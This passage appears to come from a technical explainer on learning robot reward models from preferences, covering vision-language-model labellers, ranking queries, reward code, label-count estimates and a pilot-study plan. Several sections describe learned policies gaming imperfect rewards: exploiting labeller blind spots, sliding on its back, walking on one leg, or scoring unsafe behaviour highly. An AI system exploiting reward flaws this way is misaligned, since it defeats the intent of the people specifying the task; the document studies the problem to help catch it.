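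The researchers made the Meta-World tasks easier to judge. They moved the camera, started the gripper close to the object and made the arm invisible in the images. With the arm invisible, two images look identical until the object moves, so the arm cannot learn from the labels to reach for the object. Starting the gripper close to the object presumably avoids this problem.

Each Meta-World run could use up to 20,000 queries, which would take a person 22 hours to answer, so machine labels could save the most time here. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to fixed recordings.

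### How accurate are the labels?

In the 2024 experiments, the labels were right more often than wrong on every task, and were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this more closely with five open models from 2025. They took pairs of frames from a successful demonstration, varied the gap between them, and told the models to be cautious. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for wrong answers and counts unanswered queries as zero.

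| Frames between the images | No preference given | Correct, when given | Information per query, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% | 0.01 bits |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% | 0.11 bits |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% | 0.26 bits |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% | 0.48 bits |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% | 0.70 bits |

Near-identical images are therefore almost useless as queries, while images far apart give reliable labels. The first three rows are averages over four tasks, but the last covers only two. Accuracy would probably be lower in real training, where the two images usually come from different attempts and many attempts fail.

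When Wu and colleagues used the 2024 questions, the models also tended to favour an image because of its position, often the second one, and attributed details of one image to the other. Having the model analyse each image separately before comparing them largely removed both errors. A program could also ask about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discard contradictory answers, but this would double the number of queries.

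SPEAR also trains a small network to predict whether the model will give a preference, and favours pairs that are both answerable and informative. It needed 960 queries to reach 30% success at opening a drawer, compared with 1,640 for random pairs. The number of usable labels was similar (676 for SPEAR and 729 for random pairs), so most of the reduction came from asking fewer questions that the model could not answer.

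### Are machine labels cheaper?

Each query in this comparison took about 30 seconds, and the whole SPEAR run took 9.1 hours, or 48 seconds per usable label. A person who takes 4 seconds per query and skips a fifth of them would need 5 seconds per usable label.

If human labellers were paid the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the machine labels would be cheaper only with hardware that cost less than about 75 cents an hour. At a wage of $18.95, the limit would be about $2 an hour. Wu and colleagues used eight data-centre graphics cards for their experiments, and in 2017 a cloud machine with a single card cost about $1 an hour. Labels from a large open model may therefore cost more than human ones, though smaller models and commercial services could be much cheaper. With machine labels, nobody has to sit at a screen while the policy trains, and a researcher can repeat a run without recruiting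 anyone.

### Do models from 2026 still make these mistakes?

The best evidence on recent models comes from Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots and marked when each task advanced and when it went backwards, for example because the robot dropped an object. They then showed the models two moments from the same video, one second apart.

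| Model | Progress recognised | Setbacks recognised | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 38% | 29% |

GPT-6.1 Sol judged 86.5% of the changes correctly. The published figures imply that about 90% of the changes were progress, so a program that always answered "progress" would have scored higher. A single accuracy figure can hide how often a model misses setbacks, and those mistakes matter most for a reward model because it has to penalise setbacks.

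The general-purpose models detected drops fairly well but rarely detected when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. The three best models in this test also tended to report progress when the robot completed an action that did not advance the task, so they still do not reliably distinguish contact or movement from its effect. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of the systems that compared pairs reported progress anyway.

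Recent models are better at judging whole attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored complete videos, it gave the most successful attempt at a task the highest score at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half by chance. This suggests using such models to compare finished attempts, although the resulting labels provide less information about which moment determined the outcome.

These videos show real robots, and simulated images may be easier to judge. However, still images also hide motion in a simulator, and Wang and colleagues limit their method to tasks that can be judged from images. Showing a whole sequence helps only partly. With sequences, GPT-6.1 Sol found only 24% of all setbacks, although 74% of the setbacks it reported were real.

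### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, let a machine label most pairs and ask a person about some of the others. Their labeller is LIV, an older kind of vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a text, such as "Push and open a window", but does not write answers. The program adds up the scores for the 50 images in each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. The total would be the same if the clip ran backwards, so this method also ignores the direction of motion.

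To find doubtful labels, the program compares LIV's choice with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gives that choice a probability P, the disagreement is

disagreement = −ln P

The program then does one of three things:

- **Low disagreement.** It trains the reward model on LIV's label.
- **Disagreement above 6.9.** The reward model gives LIV's choice less than a 0.1% chance, so the program reverses the label. This is close to a pseudo-label, because only the reward model supports the new answer.
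- **Anything in between.** A person labels a random selection of these pairs, as far as the budget allows. Training ignores the rest.

The boundary between low and doubtful changes during training:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels kept at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the disagreements, and β falls from 3 to 1. If ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the threshold starts at 0.69 + 0.25 + 1.2 = 2.14, and the program accepts LIV's choice if the reward model gives it at least a 12% chance. When β reaches 1, the threshold is 1.34 and the choice needs at least a 26% chance, so the program becomes stricter as the reward model improves.

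The human labels also improve LIV. Small networks added to it learn from these labels and from a second task, predicting the action that took the robot from one image to the next. Without the second task, success rose at first and then fell, probably because the early human labels described a poor policy.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on five Meta-World tasks. The main text lists opening and closing a drawer, opening and closing a window, and opening a door, but the appendix lists closing a door instead of opening a drawer. Each run used up to 30,000 labels, of which 1,000 came from humans, including 250 at the start. The policies succeeded at least as often as PEBBLE's did with 2,000 human labels. The paper shows success rates only as learning curves, so the size of any advantage is hard to judge. At 4 seconds per label, needing 1,000 fewer human labels saves 67 minutes per task.

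When LIV had already adapted to a related task, 500 human labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. The two tests were closing a drawer after closing a door, and opening a window after closing one. This fourfold saving doesn't count the labels for the earlier task. If that task took 1,000 labels, the two tasks together need 1,500 instead of 4,000, a saving of about 2.7-fold.

The paper does not say who gave the "human" labels. The main comparison alone would need about 125,000 labels, or 139 hours of answering, so a scripted teacher probably gave most or all of them. If so, the experiment does not show how well people judge the doubtful pairs, which may be the hardest.

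Without any human labels, LIV's preferences did not produce useful policies. The filter did not help, because a reward model trained on bad labels is poor at detecting them. RL-VLM-F succeeded, but with a very different labeller. Wang and colleagues also found that image-text matching scores failed on every task except balancing the pole. The need for 1,000 human labels may therefore reflect LIV's weakness, and nobody has shown that a 2026 model would need as many.

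### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can rank several images in one request, much as a person can rank several clips. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, to rank three, four or five random images of a simulated arm. The model had to give a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle.

They trained the reward model on these rankings in two ways. The *Plackett–Luce* fit uses the standard formula for rankings, which treats each ranking as a series of choices. The *Bradley–Terry* fit splits each ranking into all its pairs and applies the ordinary formula to each pair.

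Suppose four images have predicted rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the labeller ranks them in that order, the losses are similar, at 1.16 for Plackett–Luce and 1.24 for Bradley–Terry. If the labeller wrongly puts the worst image first and leaves the others in order, the losses rise to 4.2 and 7.2. The Bradley–Terry fit penalises the same mistake three times, once for each pair it affects, so it should be more sensitive to a misplaced image.

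The table shows final success rates, averaged over five runs of 100,000 steps. The oracle, which presumably uses the true reward, is an upper benchmark.

| Training method | Images per query | Open drawer | Close door | Press button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Plackett–Luce | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett–Luce | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
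| Bradley–Terry | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Bradley–Terry | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| Oracle | – | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive for each task, but this gives the Plackett–Luce fit three chances per task to do well. Averaged over all three sizes, it scored 52%, compared with 54% for Bradley–Terry with the same sizes and 55% for simple pairs. None of the differences between the two fits was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

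Using rankings did not reduce the number of requests either. Every method except RL-VLM-F used about 728 requests per run, while RL-VLM-F used 1,456 because it sends two requests for each pair. The researchers limited their program to 80 requests a minute. At that rate, 728 requests take about 9 minutes. A ranking can contain more information than a comparison of two images, but this hardly improved the policies.

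The choice of images may matter more. With only one ranking of three images per round, the robot opened the drawer 27% of the time when the images were random and 93% of the time when they came from different stages of the task. This result comes from only three runs, but it fits the finding that models are much more accurate when they compare very different images.

The researchers also had to try several tasks and camera positions before they found ones that worked, and the models did poorly on scenes involving grasping. The three published tasks are therefore probably easier than average for machine labellers.

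### Having a language model write the reward

Language models can also write the reward as program code, which requires no labels. *Eureka* (2023) and *Text2Reward* (2023) are early examples. The language model receives a description of the task and of the quantities the simulator can measure. If the task is to open a drawer, it might write a formula that subtracts the distance between the gripper and the handle and adds the distance the drawer has moved. The simulator can then calculate the reward at every step with very little computation.

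According to Wang and colleagues, such methods usually need the simulator's code and the exact positions of objects. This matters little for a hopper, whose height and speed are already in the simulator, but a lot for cloth, where the program would have to track many points. The code can also have the same faults as a hand-written reward, such as badly chosen weights.

Wu and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F and SPEAR on six Meta-World tasks, using the same open model to label images for both. The table shows success rates at the end of training.

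| Task | Text2Reward (code) | RL-VLM-F (labels) | SPEAR (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 35% | 34% | 86% |
| Close drawer | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Press button | 54% | 18% | 67% |
| Soccer | 9% | 75% | 95% |
| Close door | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Open window | 88% | 69% | 85% |
| Average | 63% | 65% | 89% |

On average, rewards written as code and rewards learned from machine labels did about equally well, but on different tasks. SPEAR starts with a coded reward, which brings the arm to the object, and switches to a reward model trained on machine labels when progress stalls. Starting with code solves the problem that early images all look equally bad. A weakness of the comparison is that PEBBLE averaged only 51% with perfect scripted labels, so the differences between methods do not come from label quality alone.

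*CoRe* (2026) also combines the two. It uses a vision-language model's preferences to design and improve a reward formula and then learns a correction from preferences between videos.

### What people still have to do

Each approach replaces some labelling with other human work:

| Approach | What people provide |
|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | A description of the goal, a clear camera view and a suitable starting position |
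| Preference VLM | A description of the goal and 500 to 1,000 labels per task |
| Ranking several images | A description of the visual signs of progress and a clear camera view |
| Reward code | A description of the goal and access to the simulator's variables |

The descriptions can be detailed. For the button task, Katkuri and colleagues told the model to compare how much of the button's shaft was still visible, and to consider where the robot's fingertips were only if there was no visible difference. Someone still had to work out what progress looks like, as with the contractors' rules in 2017.

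Someone also has to check that the model's labels match the person's preferences. In these simulated experiments, the benchmark's success test or true reward provided this check, but a new behaviour such as a backflip has neither. A person could instead label a random sample of the pairs the model has labelled. If the two agree about 90% of the time, 140 pairs are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points, and labelling them takes about 9 minutes at 4 seconds each. The person would need to repeat the check as the policy improves, because the model may label new behaviour less accurately.

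Even if a vision-language model's labels usually agree with human ones, the policy can learn to exploit the few cases that the model consistently gets wrong. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which training against a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. They also cite real-robot tests in which learned reward models scored unsafe behaviour too highly when human evaluators rejected it. People therefore need to watch the finished policy as well as check the labels, looking especially for faults that a still image would not show.

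## How many labels does a useful reward model need?

Reward models for simulated walking robots usually need a few hundred to about a thousand labels, and those for robot-arm tasks often need thousands or tens of thousands. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities, such as speed and distance to other cars, 100 labels can be enough. The number also depends on what "useful" means, because a reward model can predict people's answers well and still train a bad policy. Theory explains why some tasks need more labels than others, but it does not give a reliable number for a neural reward model, so a new task needs a pilot study.

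### Three tests of a reward model

- **Held-out accuracy.** People label some pairs that the reward model does not train on. The accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the model gives the preferred clip the higher total.
- **Normalised return.** Researchers score a policy trained on the reward model with the true reward, as in most of the earlier experiments.
- **Human approval.** People watch the finished policy and judge whether it does what they wanted.

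Christiano and colleagues used a version of each. For the first, they held out about 37% of the labels (258 of 700) when training each of their three reward models. They adjusted training to keep the loss on these labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest, which limits how far a model can memorise its training labels.

Labelling mistakes limit the held-out accuracy a reward model can reach. If 10% of the held-out labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model will agree with only about 90% of them, so an accuracy of 88% is close to the best possible.

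Normalised return depends on what the researchers divide by. In Metcalf and colleagues' results for the walker with 200 labels, PrefPPO scores 0.93 and PEBBLE 0.52. PrefPPO did not necessarily walk better, because its return was presumably divided by that of PPO, which is a weaker algorithm on this task than the SAC that PEBBLE uses.

### Why can an accurate model train a bad policy?

One reason that high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy is that training pushes the policy towards behaviour the reward model overrates. Suppose that only two of 100 held-out pairs show a simulated ant sliding on its back, and the model gets both wrong but all the others right. Its accuracy is 98%. If it predicts a reward of 3 per step for sliding and 2 for walking, the policy will learn to slide.

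A model can also put every pair in the right order but get the sizes of the gaps wrong. Suppose a fast run is worth 3, a steady walk 2 and a fall 0, and the robot falls in half of its attempts to run. Trying to run is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should walk. A reward model that scores the same three behaviours 3, 1 and 0 gets every comparison right, but its scores make trying to run look better than walking.

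A learned reward can also guide behaviour well without matching the true reward, as it did in the moving-point example from Hu and colleagues. A high normalised return does not guarantee human approval, since PEBBLE's developers found that the walker could get the maximum true reward by walking on one leg.

### Label counts across studies

The table shows some of the main results. The driving example comes from *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024). Its reward is a weighted sum of four quantities that the researchers chose in advance. Decimals in the last column are normalised returns averaged over all of training.

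| Task | Method | Teacher | Labels | Clip length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Four known features | Ten users | 70 each | Whole short run | Sensible driving |
| Hopper backflip | PEBBLE | Researchers | 50 | 1 second | Flip |
| Hopper backflip | Pairwise comparisons | Six beginners | About 260 each | 1–2 seconds | Flip |
| Hopper backflip | 2017 method | Researchers | 900 | 1.5 seconds | Repeated flips |
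| Eight Gym tasks | 2017 method | Mostly contractors | 700 queries | 1.5 seconds | Close to true-reward training |
| Walker | PEBBLE | Scripted | 1,000 | 50 steps | 0.85 |
| Walker | REED | Scripted | 500 | 50 steps | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | Scripted | 1,000 | 50 steps | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | REED | Scripted | 200 | 50 steps | 0.90 |
| Button Press | PEBBLE | Scripted | 20,000 | 25 steps | 0.72 |
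| Sweep Into | PEBBLE | Scripted | 20,000 | 25 steps | 0.53 |

The human results with the fewest labels were judged by someone watching the robot, while most of the higher counts come from a stricter numerical test. A backflip that looks right after 50 labels might score badly against a precise definition of a good backflip, if one existed. Researchers also chose the label limits themselves, so fewer labels might have worked in some rows.

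### What changes the number?

The task makes the largest difference. PEBBLE scored 0.74 on the walker with 500 labels, but needed 20,000 to reach 0.72 on Button Press. At 4 seconds per label, labelling takes 33 minutes for the walker and 22 hours for Button Press. The number of motors is a poor guide to difficulty, because an action for the Meta-World arm used in Button Press has only four numbers, while an action for Quadruped has 12.

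The number of labels needed also depends on what the networks take as input. People watch video in either case, but the reward model can learn from joint positions or from images. When Metcalf and colleagues used images of 50 by 50 pixels, PEBBLE's score on the walker with 1,000 labels fell from 0.85 to 0.11. On Button Press with 20,000 labels, it fell from 0.72 to 0.33. With images, the model has to learn to locate the robot's legs as well as learn which movements people prefer. REED can learn part of this without labels, and it reached 0.68 on the walker with 1,000 labels. Some tasks are easy even with images. PEBBLE scored 0.93 at closing a drawer with 2,500 labels, and more labels brought no improvement.

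A reward model needs fewer labels if the robot explores before the first query, as in PEBBLE, or if the model has learned from earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained model reduced the number of labels at least tenfold for opening a drawer.

The effect of wrong labels varies from task to task. Under the earlier information formula, a 10% error rate should raise the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.9. This is about right on the walker, where PEBBLE scored 0.76 with 1,000 labels from a teacher that reversed one answer in ten, and 0.74 with 500 perfect labels. On the cheetah, the mistakes hardly mattered, with scores of 0.84 and 0.86 for 500 labels of each kind. On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with mistakes gave 0.55, about the same as 500 perfect ones, and only 0.02 more than 1,000 labels with mistakes. Collecting more labels may therefore do little to make up for mistakes on a hard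 task.

Finally, the last improvements take many labels. On the walker with perfect labels, PEBBLE gained far more from its first 500 labels than from the next 500.

### Why are a few known features so cheap to learn?

In the driving task, the four features describe the distance to the nearest lane, the speed, the car's heading and the distance to another car. The reward is

reward = w₁ × lane distance + w₂ × speed + w₃ × heading + w₄ × distance to the other car

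Only the four weights are unknown, and each answer makes some of their possible values unlikely. Suppose the car in run A drives 2 metres per second faster than in run B but passes 1 metre closer to the other car, and the runs are otherwise the same. If a person prefers B, an extra metre of distance probably matters more to them than an extra 2 metres per second, so any weights that imply the opposite become unlikely.

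The answer to a well-chosen query rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations of weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference, so a model with four weighted features has only three unknowns. If each unknown has 100 possible values, there are a million combinations. Halving a million 20 times leaves about one, so 20 ideal answers would be enough. A model with six features has five unknowns and would need about 33.

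Real queries are less efficient, because people make mistakes and no available pair splits the possibilities exactly in half. Biyik and colleagues gave simulated users 60 queries on most tasks and 90 on a spacecraft-landing task with six features. They also asked ten people to answer 150 queries on each of two tasks they had no experience of. The researchers judged that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 for a robot that tosses an object into a basket.

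The clips do not have to show good behaviour. In the simulated tests, every query came from a set of 500,000 pairs of runs with random actions. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, weights learned from bad driving apply equally to good driving. A neural reward model trained on bad driving may not be accurate for good driving.

These low label counts don't include the work of choosing the features. If people care about jerky steering but no feature measures it, the model can't learn to penalise it, however many labels it gets. Computing the queries can also be slow. Finding the best driving query from scratch took 36 seconds, or 42 minutes for 70 queries. Choosing ten at a time from the prepared set reduced this to about 3 seconds per query.

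This approach goes back to work by Sadigh and colleagues in 2017. It suits tasks where an engineer can list everything that matters but does not know how much weight to give each item.

### Halving the error takes four times the labels

The halving argument works when answers are nearly always right. When the clips are close and people often disagree with their own earlier answers, the error falls more slowly. For a reward with one unknown weight, the typical error in that weight is about

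error = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p) × difference²)

Here n is the number of labels, p is the probability that a person prefers the first clip, and the difference is how far apart the clips are on the feature. This formula is the simplest case of a result that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses for rewards with many features. It omits the extra factors that turn a typical error into a guaranteed limit.

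Suppose that every pair differs by one unit and people choose each clip about half the time. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.25, which gives these errors:

| Labels | Typical error in the weight | Time at 4 seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 7 minutes |
| 400 | 0.10 | 27 minutes |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 1.8 hours |

Each halving of the error takes four times as many labels, because random mistakes average out with the square root of their number.

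More features make the error larger. If there are four features and each pair tests only one of them, 400 labels provide 100 for each weight, so the error is 0.20 instead of 0.10. In this example, the number of labels must grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the error the same.

The labels also have to cover the right behaviour. If only 20 of the 400 pairs differ in how upright the robot is, the error in the weight for posture is 0.45. If none do, the labels contain no information about posture.

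### How much of the behaviour do the labels cover?

Coverage is harder to define for a neural network, which has no fixed list of features. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, compare what the training pairs and the test pairs can reveal. Take any two reward functions that the model could learn, and measure how much they disagree about the gaps between clips:

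coverage = smallest value of (disagreement on training pairs / disagreement on test pairs)

Disagreement is the average squared difference between the two functions' gaps. Suppose all the labelled clips show a hopper on the ground, while the new policy jumps. Two reward functions can agree on every labelled clip but disagree on jumping. Coverage is then zero, and adding more labels to the old clips cannot show which function is right.

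For a fixed way of producing pairs, their limit on held-out accuracy has this form:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a gap above k − constant × model complexity / (k² × coverage)

The gap is the difference between the two total rewards, and k can be any positive number. The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and falls as labels accumulate. When the gap is large, the model can rank a pair correctly despite errors in the predicted rewards, so it needs fewer labels. Close pairs need more labels because halving k multiplies the second term by four.

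Pukdee and colleagues study a setup in which a labeller picks the best of N candidates and the program pairs that candidate with one of the others. When N is large, the preferred candidate is usually much better than the one it is paired with, but few pairs compare middling candidates.

On chatbot responses, 2,048 labels on pairs from groups of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels on ordinary pairs. In a synthetic test with 131,072 labels, ordinary pairs were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than pairs from groups of eight. Large groups therefore help most when labels are scarce.

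The fourfold saving could disappear if people did the labelling. Finding the best of 16 candidates takes 15 pairwise comparisons, so the 2,048 labels would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues state that finding the best of N takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A person could look at all 16 together, but with video clips this would take much longer than comparing two. The study used a reward model to pick the best response, so it does not measure human time, and it leaves the effect on trained policies to future work.

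### What can active selection save in theory?

According to Zhao and Jun, earlier guarantees for active selection cover only the worst case, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to d/√T for d features and T labels. These guarantees are the same for easy and hard tasks with the same number of features. Zhao and Jun derive a limit that depends on how close the pairs in the task are.

Their method estimates the gap for each pair, along with a margin of error. If the estimate is 3 and the margin is 2, the gap must be positive, so the pair needs no more labels even though the margin is wide. If the estimate is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, the better clip is still unknown. A simple version of the method always asks about the pair with the largest value of

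remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

The main example has d pairs, each testing a separate weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. A method that uses only the margins of error needs labels in proportion to d/ε², because it reduces every margin to the level that the hardest pair requires. The new method needs labels in proportion to d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110. The true label counts would include constants and logarithms, but the example shows how many labels a method can waste on pairs that are already settled.

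This reduction in labels may not carry over to robots. The method aims to rank every pair correctly, so it uses most of its labels on the closest pairs. Training a good policy may not require those labels, since a robot can walk well even if the reward model cannot rank two nearly identical steps. The version with a full guarantee also asks every selected query again at the end, because the statistical result does not cover labels for pairs that were chosen using earlier answers.

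### Where the theory stops applying

The guarantees rest on assumptions that the usual training loop breaks:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features. A neural network learns its own features, and they change during training.
- The model can represent the labeller's true preferences exactly. If people judge by regret, a model that adds up rewards may not be able to.
- The pairs that matter stay the same. In the training loop, they change with the policy.
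- Mistakes are random and independent. Faults that every labeller overlooks are neither.

Treating each network weight as a feature does not solve the first problem. The 2017 reward model for the Hopper had about 5,000 weights. With 700 labels, the rule in the earlier example would give an error of 2 × √(5,000/700) = 5.3 per weight, which is too large to be useful if the weights are around 1. The policy still learned to hop. Many different sets of weights produce almost the same predicted rewards, so the labels do not have to determine each weight.

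### Do real learning curves follow the square-root rule?

The results from Metcalf and colleagues allow a rough check of the square-root rule. The shortfall in the table is 1 minus PEBBLE's normalised return with a perfect scripted teacher. If the shortfall followed the rule, four times as many labels would cut it by 50%.

| Task | Labels | Shortfall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 to 200 | 0.79 to 0.48 | 39% |
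| Walker | 250 to 1,000 | 0.41 to 0.15 | 63% |
| Cheetah | 50 to 200 | 0.65 to 0.29 | 55% |
| Quadruped | 50 to 200 | 0.62 to 0.46 | 26% |
| Quadruped | 500 to 2,000 | 0.44 to 0.06 | 86% |
| Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 0.63 to 0.34 | 46% |
| Button Press | 5,000 to 20,000 | 0.52 to 0.28 | 46% |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 to 10,000 | 0.85 to 0.72 | 15% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 to 20,000 | 0.83 to 0.47 | 43% |
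| Walker, from images | 250 to 1,000 | 0.91 to 0.89 | 2% |

Button Press fits the rule well and the cheetah is close, but Quadruped and Sweep Into improve slowly at first and much faster later. Each score is an average over ten runs and could easily be off by 0.06, but an error of that size is too small to explain the largest departures from the rule.

The rule describes errors in the learned reward, not the shortfall in the policy's return. A small improvement in the reward model may not affect the return until the robot can stand up, and may then raise it a lot. Once the policy has found a good gait, further improvements may not matter. The shortfall can also be negative, unlike a measure of pure error. With 2,000 labels on Quadruped, for example, REED reached a normalised return of 1.3.

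A flat curve can therefore mean that the robot has barely started to learn, as with the walker that learned from images, or that it is already doing well, as with PEBBLE on the cheetah, which levelled off after 500 labels. Someone has to watch the robot to tell which is the case.

### Estimating the number for a new task

A small pilot can measure most of what the calculation needs:

1. Write down the criteria and what would count as success. For example, people should accept at least 84% of the finished policy's attempts.

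2. Ask two or three of the intended labellers to judge about 100 pairs each, and repeat 20 of the pairs. This gives the time per query, the share of "can't tell" answers and a first idea of how consistent people are.

3. Train separate policies with 100, 200 and 400 labels, with three runs for each. This takes 2,100 labels, or 2.3 hours at 4 seconds each. Separate runs are better than checking one long run at three points, because a policy that is still receiving labels is at an earlier stage of training.

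4. Ask people to judge attempts by each finished policy without knowing how many labels it had. With 100 attempts, the measured acceptance rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

5. Extend the curve to the target, using more than one assumption about its shape.

Suppose that people reject 45% of attempts after 200 labels and 32% after 400, and the target is 16%. This drop fits the square-root rule, under which reaching the target would take 1,600 labels. If each doubling of labels instead cut the rejection rate by 40%, about 1,000 would be enough. If it cut the rate by only 20%, about 3,400 would be needed. At 4 seconds per query, with a fifth of queries unanswered, labelling would take between 1.4 and 4.8 hours. That range is narrow enough to plan one training run, but a proportionally similar range for an arm task could span several working weeks.

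A scripted teacher can help researchers choose between these curves. They can give it the error rate from the pilot and run it on a similar benchmark task without using any labellers' time. The result is a guide to the shape of the curve, but not to the exact number of labels needed.

During the full run, held-out comparisons should come from the current policy. The easiest way to get them is to test the reward model on each new batch of labels before training on it. Some pairs in each batch have to be chosen at random, because a selection rule that favours uncertain pairs would make the model look less accurate than it is. With 50 random pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so it makes sense to combine several batches.

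A reasonable rule is to stop labelling when three conditions hold:

- Accuracy on recent random pairs is within about 5 percentage points of the ceiling set by people's own mistakes.
- People no longer clearly prefer the current policy to the one from half as many labels.
- People still accept the behaviour after the policy has trained for a while without new labels.

The third condition matters because the walkers in the crowd experiment fell behind only after labelling had ended. If the policy gets worse at this stage, people can label clips of the new fault and repeat the check. It is therefore sensible to reserve part of the label budget, perhaps a fifth, until the policy seems finished.
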